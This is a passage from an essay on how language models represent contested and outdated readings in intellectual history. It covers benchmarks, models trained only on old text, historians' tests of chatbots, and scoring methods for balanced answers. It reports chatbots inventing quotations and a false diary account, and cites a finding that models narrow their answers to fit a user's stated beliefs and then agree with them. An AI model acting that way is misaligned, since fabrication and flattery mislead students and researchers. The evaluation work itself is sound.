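None of these audits includes questions about what a past thinker meant. A future audit could include such questions on topics where specialists have largely abandoned an older standard reading, and record whether the answers follow the older or newer scholarship. If models repeat the most common account, they will probably keep giving the old reading wherever most of the available text still presents it.

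Kant is a suitable topic because few specialists now think he simply identified bodies with mental states, although Feder and Garve's comparison of him with Berkeley made that reading standard for generations. An auditor could ask the model "What did Kant think physical objects are?", which does not mention Berkeley or any dispute.

Before anyone collects answers, specialists would write down a few claims that belong to the older reading and a few that belong to the scholarship that replaced it. For Kant, an older claim might be "Physical objects are just ideas in our minds", and a revised one "Kant did not simply equate physical objects with mental states". Other specialists would confirm that each claim is on the right list. Graders would then count the claims of each kind that an answer asserts:

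generation score = (revised claims − older claims) ÷ (revised claims + older claims)

An answer's score runs from −1, if it wholly follows the older scholarship, to +1, if it wholly follows the revised scholarship. An answer that asserts three older claims and one revised claim scores −0.5. Graders would not count a claim that the answer only attributes to someone, since "Many early readers thought Kant agreed with Berkeley" is true and belongs in a good answer. They would separately record how many answers assert no claim from either list, because the test could otherwise miss vague answers.

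A model that always gave the latest book's reading would do very well on topics where a newer reading has replaced the standard one. The audit therefore also needs topics where a challenge to the standard reading failed to convince specialists and the best answer keeps the older view. Open disputes, such as the one between one-world and two-world readers of Kant, would instead need to be scored on whether the answer describes both sides. The researchers could draw topics at random from old textbooks to avoid choosing only famous reversals.

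A low score would show that a model follows older scholarship but not why. To investigate the cause, researchers could use an open model such as Olmo and count how often the older and the revised claims appear in its training data. Critics also mention the claims they reject, so someone would have to read a sample of the passages to see whether each writer endorses the claim or attacks it. The researchers could then repeat the questions under different conditions.

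| Main cause of the answers | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Repetition in the training text | Scores follow the counts, even before post-training |
| Post-training | Scores differ before and after post-training |
| Wording of the question | Scores differ when the question mentions the dispute |
| Retrieval | Scores differ when the model can search the web |

The most informative topics would be those on which the training text and the specialists disagree, such as topics where textbooks lag behind research. If the revised reading is also the most common one in the training text, a high score could mean either that the model repeats the most common reading or that it gives weight to specialists, and the researchers could not tell which. They would need several dozen topics where the two differ, because repeated questions about Kant still cover only one topic. Guey and colleagues allowed for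 this by treating the answers about each invention as a group.

Compiling the specialists' lists of outdated claims would be the hardest part. Some specialists would object that the older reading of Kant was never as crude as its critics claim, or that it is coming back into favour. If they could not agree on which claims are outdated, the researchers would have to classify the topic as an open dispute, even if a model's answers about it had looked old-fashioned.

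## How models handle primary sources

Historians who doubted the usual picture of Herbert Spencer went back to his books, and those who wanted to check Irenaeus compared his account with the *Apocryphon of John*. A model that could do the same would depend less on whichever commentary its training data repeats most. It would have to read words in the senses they had when the document was written, and notice when the document contradicts the usual account of it. So far, researchers have tested models' grasp of old language much more than their ability to correct an account.

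### Imitating the prose of 1914

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They dated the results with a smaller model trained to estimate when a text was written. GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose, and showing it 20 examples instead of one did not help.

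Fine-tuning worked better. After further training on about two thousand period passages, GPT-4o-mini wrote continuations whose estimated dates closely matched those of real books. Expert readers, however, could often still identify the real text. The researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that are understood differently today, such as beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. For each question, the readers saw four unlabelled answers, only one of them from a period book, and tried to pick the real one. They chose it 56 per cent of the time, a fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's 10 per cent.

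In an earlier version of this test, three experts judged single answers as plausible or anachronistic for 1914. They agreed on 79.4 per cent of them, but this is only moderate agreement because they called most answers plausible and so would often have agreed by chance. They also often had to look things up. Even specialists find anachronism hard to judge without a real passage to compare, so an audit that relies on graders' impressions would miss some of it.

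### Writing from a particular point of view

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Nearly all the answers come from the texts themselves. To check whether models had memorised such books, the researchers removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to restore them. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

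Each question describes the writer whose answer the model should approximate. One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, and the model should answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians and pointed out that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by a colonial commission that considered Macaulay's advocacy decisive. The correct answer is one side's reading in terms that side would have used, whether or not that side was right. A good summary of a contested interpretation also needs such readings.

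When a question requires a model to write a passage or a line of dialogue, a judging model compares the answer with real passages and several decoys. The researchers set the scale so that a real passage would average 90.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing in context | Facts and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
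| GPT-5.4, wrong writer described | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 on writing in context implies that human readers would prefer the newer model's answer roughly 73 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 received one of the wrong writer, its score fell by almost 14 points, so the model was using the descriptions and not just producing generic old-fashioned prose.

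The best models still exaggerate period features, putting "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where nobody would have said them and making female characters too pious. Older models also include knowledge from after the period. When asked to write as an American army engineer in 1861, GPT-4o wrote that smooth-bore and rifled guns would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The engineer did not know that rifled guns would replace smooth-bores, so this is a small case of what Skinner called prolepsis.

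Some anachronisms are hard to see. An 1888 medical textbook said that "the real cause" of blood flow was the stroke of the heart's ventricle. A present-day model wrote that "the primary driver" was the heart's contraction and relaxation. Every word in the second sentence existed in 1888, but "real cause" implies a single explanation, while "primary driver" allows for others. A model that paraphrased Locke or Kant this way could change an argument without getting any fact wrong.

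Models are better at recognising period writing than at producing it. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored less than half marks and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the real passage. The reasoning models chose the real passage 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is encouraging because historians checking a source need to recognise what does not belong in its period and seldom need to imitate period writing.

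A model might pick out a real historical passage only because the alternative reads like machine writing. In an informal trial, researchers showed Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and asked which two did not come from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It identified one, a fake, because the sentence named no fabric or type of sleeve, which is a clue about how models write. The other was a real British sentence from decades earlier, and the model identified it from evidence a historian would also use: "pelisse" and "gros de Naples" had dropped out of fashion writing by the 1870s.

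### Models that stop at a date

Training a model only on older text is the surest way to keep later ideas out of it. In their 2025 experiment, Underwood and colleagues also tried GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the style of the period far better than GPT-4o did, but wrote less coherently.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger "vintage" model, Talkie-1930. According to the project's model page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm), the developers trained Talkie-1930 on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computation. Chronologic lists this twin as "Talkie web".

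This pair allows a comparison that auditors of commercial chatbots cannot make. Talkie-1930's training data should not include Hofstadter's 1944 book or any textbook that repeats its argument. If both models continued a sentence about Spencer and only the modern one mentioned social Darwinism, text written after 1930 would be the likely cause. The difference between old print and web pages might also contribute.

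Chronologic compared the probability each model assigned to the real answer with the probabilities it assigned to the decoys. On the writing questions, Talkie-1930 ranked the real answer first 24.9 per cent of the time and its modern twin 13.6 per cent. On gap-filling, the figures were 39.5 and 18.2 per cent. Part of this advantage probably comes from style, since a model trained on web pages assigns low probability to genuine old prose.

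A cut-off date for training data removes only later commentary. For Kant, a 1930 cut-off excludes Strawson and Allison but leaves more than a century of commentary influenced by Feder and Garve. A model trained only on text from before the Nag Hammadi discovery would mostly learn Irenaeus's account of the Gnostics.

Later text also gets into the training data by accident. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that Talkie could name the American president of 1936. The Decoder explains that such leaks happen when a library catalogue gives the wrong date, or when a 1925 book enters the collection in a 1960 edition with a new preface. For intellectual history, a modern preface is the worst kind of leak, because the cut-off is supposed to exclude material like a later editor's introduction to Spencer.

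Teaching such a model to answer questions is another way modern knowledge can leak in, since the example conversations usually come from living people or current models. For TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cut-off, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if all its words, apart from common function words such as "the", came from the historical passage behind it. However, Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge. The cut-off seems to have worked in general. In a test with 2,344 historical events, period models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event.

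Print is a biased record even without leaks. One collection of books from Harvard's library supplies 97.7 per cent of TypewriterLM's text. Underwood and colleagues warn that published writing mostly reflects elite experience, and say that testing a model of ordinary people in 1850 would need a very different benchmark. A model of library books could show how nineteenth-century authors wrote about competition, but it would provide little evidence of whether businessmen had picked up Darwinian ideas.

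Less text is also available in languages other than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, a small fraction of Talkie's training data. An English period model would mostly reflect the English reception of a German author such as Kant.

A cut-off date doesn't give a model a single point of view. Talkie's training text covers many decades and probably leans towards the later ones. When its chat version wrote for a given year, the text read on average as if it came from about 13 years later. It also scored only 32.9 on writing in context, less than half GPT-5.6's score. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the first convincing historical chatbots will be models that reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than models without knowledge of the present. They cite Gadamer's idea that understanding brings together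 the horizons of past and present. Their approach seems right for conversation, but a researcher who wants to measure the influence of later commentary still needs a model that was not trained on it.

### Tests of historical research

Early tests of models' historical knowledge were multiple-choice. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, published in 2024, drew four-choice questions from a databank on 600 past societies. Seven models scored between 33.6 and 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25. All seven models are now obsolete, and multiple-choice questions test recall more than research skills.

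*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called ProHist-Bench. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations through which China selected its officials for more than 1,300 years, along with 10,891 criteria for scoring the answers. Some questions require a definition or a set of facts, and others require an argument from evidence. On these, the best of 18 models, a version of Qwen3, scored 28.14 out of 100, and most scored below 20.

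About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. They averaged 29.33 from memory and 60.67 when they could consult references. The leading models scored about 34 in this comparison, slightly better than the historians did from memory but much worse than they did with references.

Looking things up did not help the models in the same way. When Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 100 passages from Chinese Wikipedia instead of 10, its score fell from 27.35 to 25.51. They blame the shortage of good historical material in Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do with the right documents.

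Models were weakest at "viewpoint integration", which means presenting the main scholarly views on a question and connecting them. Most models met between 2 and 12 per cent of the criteria for this skill, and the best met about 23 per cent. Summarizing a contested interpretation requires it more than any other skill the benchmark measures. But only 97 of the 10,891 criteria test it, and the historians discarded questions that were too contested for stable criteria, which would probably have excluded disputes like the one over Kant's appearances.

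The low scores are also partly due to the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 12.99 to 26.01 when the prompt set out the parts of a historical analysis and included an instruction to give rival views wherever historians disagree. DeepSeek-R1 judged all the answers, including its own. The scores it gave correlated with historians' scores at 0.77 on a sample of 50, which is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank models with similar scores.

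Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, argue that historians should build their own benchmarks, because choosing a test's categories involves interpretation. They also warn that models trained mainly on current text may flatten older concepts. For tracing how a term such as "energy" changed, they recommend considering models like BERT, which represent each word using the context on both sides of it and do not write answers. A historian can use these models to find where usage shifted, then work out why. They take more technical skill to use than chatbots, which may be why chatbots dominate historians' published reports.

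### What historians report

Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan, tested chatbots on a diary they could not have read. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes the diary, which was kept during the war by a 16-year-old schoolgirl named Setsuko. Her family printed it privately in 2019, and it is not online. In August 1944, Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside when she read a newspaper report about the mass suicide of Japanese civilians on the island of Saipan. She wrote that she hoped to become as strong as the women who had died.

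Sand asked three systems what Setsuko's diary said about Saipan. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no public record of the diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini Pro placed Setsuko on the island as a typist and began her diary with "Now begins our cave life", a line from a soldier's diary that popular accounts of the battle often quote. In Gemini's version she moves from pride to disillusionment, nearly the reverse of the real entry. Sand calls this the lowest common denominator problem, in which the most popular sources displace all others.

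Gemini attributed the familiar story of the battle to a witness, which is worse than just repeating it, because a student who thought she was checking the story against a primary source would have found it confirmed. Sand hesitates to generalise from one quick search, and the test did not show how the models would read the diary if they had it.

In *The Presence of Absence*, Lorna Waddington (2026), who teaches the history of genocide at Leeds, describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It gave her one good lead and three bad answers, all with the same confidence. It named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. In the same session it pointed her to a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary, and she found that the entry was real. In a later session it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another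 it gave her a "scholarly" link that led to a neo-Nazi edition.

She also gave Gemini a passage from *Mein Kampf* to analyse. It attributed the passage to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932, and built a plausible context around the mistake. The model had the text and still failed at external criticism. On another occasion, a system started to read the record of a 1939 conference between Hitler and his commanders, then responded that it could not process the document.

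AI tools have led Waddington to Japanese foreign ministry records she did not know existed, and have let her build archival databases in days instead of months. She describes training data as an archive, shaped by what people chose to record and digitise. Her students learn to look for what an answer leaves out.

*GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes the most impressive success. Mark Humphries, a Canadian historian, had spent many hours trying to find out who drew an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior. He gave the problem to GPT-6.2 Astra, expecting it to fail. In 22 minutes the model searched public sources, proposed an artist named Chabot, and predicted that a little-known document in a paper archive would prove it. The document, a 162-page diary according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies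 author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), confirmed that Chabot was the artist.

Humphries (2026) reports in *The Implications of Fast History* that two public historians, Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier for a museum exhibit but had not published their finding or posted it online. Humphries had initially thought it unlikely that a human could have done the same. The historians' finding makes the model's result more credible, because separate investigations reached the same name and the model had no published answer to copy. It also shows that the task was real historical work, because professionals had been paid to do it.

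### Comparing the reports

These historians' findings are compatible. Humphries gave a problem with mostly public evidence to a model that could search for a long time. Sand asked a short question about a text that no system could access. In *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, another optimistic report, Cameron Blevins supplied Claude Code and Gemini with a folder of scanned documents about the speed of mail and ended up with an interactive map without transcribing any of the data by hand. Models seem to do best when they are given the evidence or can find it, although Waddington's passage from *Mein Kampf* shows that this is not always enough.

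The model version matters too. Humphries was using a newer model than the others, and IH PAN's *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again* (2026) describes invented answers as less of a problem than three years ago, though they still occur. Because the failures Waddington found recur across systems from different makers, she thinks they are not bugs that a patch will fix. The recurrence is good evidence of a shared cause, but weaker evidence that the cause is permanent, given how much scores on Chronologic rose in two years.

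A single example can show that a model is able to do a task, or that users cannot assume it will succeed, but not how often it succeeds. Humphries chose one puzzle, and nobody knows how many similar puzzles would have produced a confident wrong name. To find out, historians could collect a hundred attributions that archivists have settled but not published, and count how many a model gets right, gets wrong or declines to answer.

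Each of these historians could also check the answer. Sand had translated the diary, Waddington knew her book, and Humphries had a prediction that an archive could confirm. Most readers have no such way to check. Finn and Khosrowi (2026), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"*, add that people who use a chatbot to search an archive may mistake the digitised part for a complete view of the past. In Humphries's case, the decisive evidence was Chabot's diary, which was on paper.

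His case was also about who made something, which a document can settle. Whether a model can correct the accepted account of what someone thought is a separate question, and a famous thinker would be a poor test. A leading model was probably trained on both Spencer's writing and the scholarship about him, so if it describes him as an opponent of colonialism, it may be repeating his modern defenders instead of checking what he wrote in 1851.

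An unpublished document like Setsuko's diary would make a better test. A researcher could give a model the popular account of Saipan and her diary entry, then ask what she believed about the battle and how she knew. Sand asks his students a similar question. An answer based on a close reading of the entry would be that she was repeating a newspaper and had never been near the fighting.

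## What counts as a balanced answer

A teacher who has Setsuko's diary can compare a model's account of Saipan with it. An account of the dispute over Kant is harder to grade, because the *Critique* doesn't show who disagrees about it or how much space each side deserves. The grader needs a standard for describing disagreement. Wikipedia's editors, AI companies and the US government have all written one, mostly for politics and current affairs, and researchers have tried to turn such standards into a score.

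### Due weight and the secondary literature

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint" in those sources. Editors call this due weight. They judge a view's prominence by how widely it appears in reliable sources, not by how many editors or members of the public hold it. They may leave a view out of a general article if only a tiny minority holds it.

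The policy would produce a decent answer on Kant. An article that followed it would describe the one-world and two-world readings, attribute each to named scholars, give them space in line with the scholarly literature, and state neither as fact.

A companion policy forbids original research. Editors can quote the *Critique*, but they need a published secondary source for any interpretation of it, and they can't combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains. So an editor who studies the book and decides that the less popular reading explains it better can't give that reading more space. She would have to publish her argument elsewhere and wait for other scholars to take it up. The two policies are designed to make articles follow the dominant secondary literature.

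The labour historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described the effect in the Chronicle of Higher Education in 2012. Wikipedia's article on the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago stated that prosecutors had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bomb. Messer-Kruse knew from the trial records that they had offered such evidence. Other editors reversed his corrections, at first because he relied on primary sources and later, after he had published his findings, because most historians still held the older view.

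Wikipedia's editors adopted the due weight rule because its volunteers are mostly anonymous and cannot easily tell a historian who has read the trial records from a crank who claims to have read them. They can, however, check whether a published source supports a sentence. The rule also makes an encyclopedia slow to reflect new scholarship. One that followed due weight in 1940 would have described the Gnostics largely as their opponents did.

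Due weight is still better than repetition bias, because it discounts study guides and blogs no matter how many there are. But it filters sources by quality, not independence. If thirty respectable scholars took their view of Kant from one review, an editor would normally count them as thirty separate sources.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which the company organised around five values. Two of these, honesty and human agency, bear on disputed readings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as including being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about", and human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose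 and act for themselves". On Kant, honesty would require a model to disclose that specialists disagree, and agency would favour giving the student some of the disputed passages.

Older versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had more specific rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two from February 2025, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

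Rules this general leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. Under a similar statement, a model should generally fulfil requests from anywhere on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI acknowledged that people could interpret this statement in many ways and so use it to justify different rankings of the same answers. When OpenAI compared a model's rankings with those of members of the public, the rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

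According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A student might ask, "Why did Kant believe in two separate worlds?" Many specialists reject the premise of that question, and a balanced answer would mention this before explaining the two-world reading.

In its equivalent document, a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and to avoid loaded terms. Anthropic applies this mainly to disputes that arise from differing values or ambiguous evidence, and says it does not justify false balance. The guidance covers the dispute over what Kant meant by "appearances", where the evidence is ambiguous, but not the question of whether he thought tables were illusions.

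Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to argue for a position it doesn't hold in terms that the position's supporters would recognise. This resembles Skinner's rule that an account of a thinker must be one the thinker could have accepted, except that here living supporters can judge the account. The test is demanding because an answer can name the one-world reading and still describe it in a way that Allison's followers would reject.

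In November 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on political topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and a model graded whether the two answers were equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs but acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28 per cent of its answers. Two equally one-sided essays count as an even-handed pair, so a model can score high on the first measure and low on the second. Sonnet 4.5 was also the main grader, and newer models have since replaced it.

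A similar test for intellectual history would have a model make the best case for each reading of Kant. This would reveal a model that argues well for the one-world reading and badly for the two-world reading, but not how the model answers a student who has no side in mind and asks what Kant thought objects were.

### The federal order

President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful, to prioritise historical accuracy, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It also requires ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

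In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance telling agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy. The guidance did not set a test for historical answers.

A model would probably comply with the order if it told a civil servant that scholars disagree about Kant, regardless of which readings it mentioned or how much space it gave them. The order is harder to apply to political thinkers. Some historians argue that Locke's theory of property served to justify taking land from Native Americans. They present this as a conclusion from evidence, including Locke's work for the Carolina colony, but a critic could call it an ideological judgment. The order contains no procedure for deciding who is right. Its historical example is an image generator that changed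 the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, which is a factual error. Wikipedia's standard is more useful for Locke because it at least directs editors to the scholarly literature.

### Coverage and validity

Researchers have tried to measure balance by comparing an answer with a list of views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research, set out two simple measures:

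coverage = reference views that the answer includes ÷ all views in the reference set

validity = reference views that the answer includes ÷ all views in the answer

Suppose specialists draw up a reference set of four readings of Kant: the two-world reading, Allison's and Langton's versions of the one-world reading, and a reading on which there is only one object but appearances depend on experience. A model's answer presents the two-world reading, Allison's reading, and the claim that Kant thought objects were illusions. The answer includes two of the four readings in the set, so its coverage is 0.5. Two of the three readings it presents are in the set, so its validity is about 0.67.

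Coverage and validity are used together because a model can score well on either one alone with a poor answer. It can raise its coverage by listing every view anyone has ever held, which lowers its validity, or get perfect validity by giving one safe view, which leaves its coverage low.

The scores depend on how finely the specialists divide the readings. If they merged Allison's and Langton's into a single one-world reading, the same answer's coverage would rise to 0.67. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to use the same list of readings for both.

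Grading also requires deciding whether an answer contains a view, and in large tests another model usually does this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that current models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text and misclassify concessions. Writing about Kant contains many concessions, so a grading model could credit an answer with presenting the two-world reading because of a sentence that grants its appeal only to dismiss it.

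### The OvertonScore

Overton pluralism is the aim of setting out the whole range of reasonable views on a question in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public will take seriously. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking people whether they felt that the answers represented their views.

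The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions about politics and values. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented that opinion, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers covered, averaged over all the questions.

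Participants formed six groups on a question about gun control. An answer that represented only the 61 per cent who wanted stricter laws and a group of about 5 per cent with a mixed position would cover two of the six viewpoints and score 0.33. If the score were weighted by the number of people in each group, the same answer would get about 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that represented exactly one group per question would have scored 0.17, and a combination of the best answers from all eight would have scored only 0.69. The weighted scores averaged 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 for a model that represented only the largest group each time, so the models often failed to represent even that group. The cut-off explains some of this, because a group that felt fairly well represented, at 3.9, counted as missing. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier.

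Poole-Dayan and colleagues then compared their scores with Model Slant, a study in which people judged which of two answers leaned further to the left or right. Models with more coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). This may be because a bland centrist answer offends nobody, even though it represents few people, while an answer that spells out several views includes something for each reader to dislike.

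The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison used seven models and 15 questions, and with seven data points, a correlation of that size arises by chance more than a third of the time. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) write in *Coordinates of Capability* that the comparison proves that covering many views differs from giving safe, centrist answers. The two differ by definition, but whether models have to trade one for the other is still an open question.

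Asking 1,208 people is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but they calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time and keeping those of the other seven. The rank correlation between Gemini's predicted scores for all eight models and the human scores is only about 0.26. Gemini put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while the participants put it seventh. This is a reason to be wary of automated scores, particularly if developers reward models for them in training, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

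Rankings also depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 did best over all 60 questions and worst on the political ones. If scores carry over so poorly from personal values to politics, they are probably weak evidence of how a model would describe a dispute over Kant.

### Scoring answers about Kant

The PhilPapers figures allow a different kind of score, which compares how often a model gives each answer with how often philosophers do. A common measure is total variation distance:

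distance = ½ × the sum, over all the answers, of |model's share − philosophers' share|

The distance between a model's answers and the survey responses is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It runs from 0, when the shares match exactly, to 1, when they do not overlap. In the survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents chose one world, 34.9 per cent two worlds, and 20.1 per cent something else. A model that always answers "two worlds" is 45.4 points too low on the first answer, 65.1 too high on the second and 20.1 too low on the third. Half the total of these differences is about 65 points, which gives a distance of 0.65.

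| The model's behaviour over many conversations | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| Always answers "two worlds" | 0.65 |
| Always answers "one world" | 0.55 |
| Gives each answer half the time | 0.20 |
| Answers "one world" 65% of the time and "two worlds" 35% | 0.20 |
| Always describes both readings, and the grader files this under "other" | 0.80 |

The model that splits evenly scores much better than the one that always answers "two worlds". But it still presents a single reading to each student as settled fact, and some students get one reading while others get the other. The total doesn't show this false consensus. The model in the last row gets the worst score, though it may be giving the best answers. This could easily happen, because *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that post-training shifts models towards longer answers that combine several of the views they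 would otherwise have given separately.

Asking the model to estimate what share of philosophers hold each view would avoid this problem. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the percentages a model states and the frequencies of its own answers are different quantities, so a researcher has to report which one a score describes.

Another problem is that the models in the third and fourth rows of the table favour one world to different degrees but get the same distance of 0.20, which consists entirely of the missing "other" answers. Leaving out "other" would cut the even splitter's distance to 0.07. Using the survey's corrected figures instead of the raw ones would make it 0.11. Such choices could easily determine which of two models looks better.

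The distance also does not measure whether a model gives good reasons. A model could estimate the percentages perfectly and still claim that most philosophers favour one world because Kant never wrote of "things in themselves", when in fact he often used the phrase. It could cite no passage from the *Critique*, or cite the 1787 preface in support of the wrong reading. As Wu and Bodhwani note, matching how often people give an answer does not show that a model has recovered their reasons for giving it.

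The distance also would not show that a model had mixed up the schools. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose an answer. A model that reverses the groups matches the overall total exactly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. On Kant, a model could wrongly attribute the two-world reading to Allison and the one-world reading to Strawson without increasing the distance.

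### Settled questions

Rewarding coverage could encourage false balance, especially under the definition of a reasonable view that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt. That definition includes any answer with "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" and any answer that large parts of the population would accept. The second criterion may suit a question about gun control, but in intellectual history it would admit popular mistakes, such as the belief that Spencer supported colonialism.

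The best reply is to let specialists draw up the reference set and to drop the second clause. If the specialists leave out the claim that Kant thought objects were illusions, a model that includes it scores lower on validity. If they agree that only one answer is defensible, a model that gives that answer has full coverage.

This reply doesn't deal with proportion. If a reading in the reference set has only one living defender, an answer can give it as many paragraphs as the main readings and still get perfect marks for coverage and validity. Weighting the views by their support would not help, because the weights only reduce the penalty for leaving out a minor view. Wikipedia's rule is better here, and graders could borrow from it by checking whether an answer tells the reader how much support each reading has.

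### Whose list

Whoever writes the reference set decides which viewpoints a model can get credit for. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people cannot choose a viewpoint nobody offers them, so even a varied group of judges won't reveal what the set omits, such as Millican's view of Hume.

No reference set of readings is neutral, but textbooks and encyclopedia entries also depend on someone's selection, which their authors usually don't explain. A written reference set at least lets critics see what is missing. Its compilers could record who proposed each reading, who judged it defensible and who objected, and could ask scholars in Germany, Japan and Brazil as well as in the United States. None of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed met their criteria for comparing the views that different countries or groups consider reasonable. If a model ranks first against the American set and fifth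 against the German one, researchers should publish both results.

### Counting scholars and weighing evidence

Another objection is that all these scores replace evidence with headcounts. A model that matched majority opinion in the decades after Feder and Garve's review would have put Kant close to Berkeley and scored well. Agreement among scholars is stronger evidence when they reached it independently, as Tucker argued, and no distance or coverage score accounts for this.

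Still, only a count of some kind can show a student how much support each reading has. Graders could mark the evidence separately, by requiring an answer to cite one passage that supports each reading and one that is hard to reconcile with it. For the two-world reading, the supporting passage might be the 1781 sentence that calls bodies "a species of my representations", and the difficult one might be the 1787 preface on considering the same objects from two sides. For the one-world reading, the two passages would switch roles. Anyone with a copy of the *Critique* could check them. In 1800 this rule would have required a defender of the Berkeley reading to mention Kant's angry reply to it.

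### Whether a model should take a side

A model could say which reading is stronger, as historians do with their students, but there are good reasons to hesitate. A professor gives an opinion to a lecture hall of students who also hear from other professors, while a popular model gives its opinion to millions of people. If that opinion came from repetition in the training data, it would reinforce whichever reading was already more popular, especially since some of the model's readers would go on to write textbooks.

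A model may also adjust its answer to the person asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views when given the user's beliefs. If a student mentions liking the two-world reading, the model might say less about the rival reading and then say it agrees with the student.

But a rule that models must never take a side would also create false balance, because it would make a weak reading look as good as a strong one. And it would not remove the model's preferences, which could still affect the order of the readings or the quality of the arguments for each. Readers can argue with a preference more easily when the model states it.

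The most defensible policy is for a model to describe the dispute without being asked, and to give an assessment only when a reader wants one. The assessment should rest on passages and include what counts against it:

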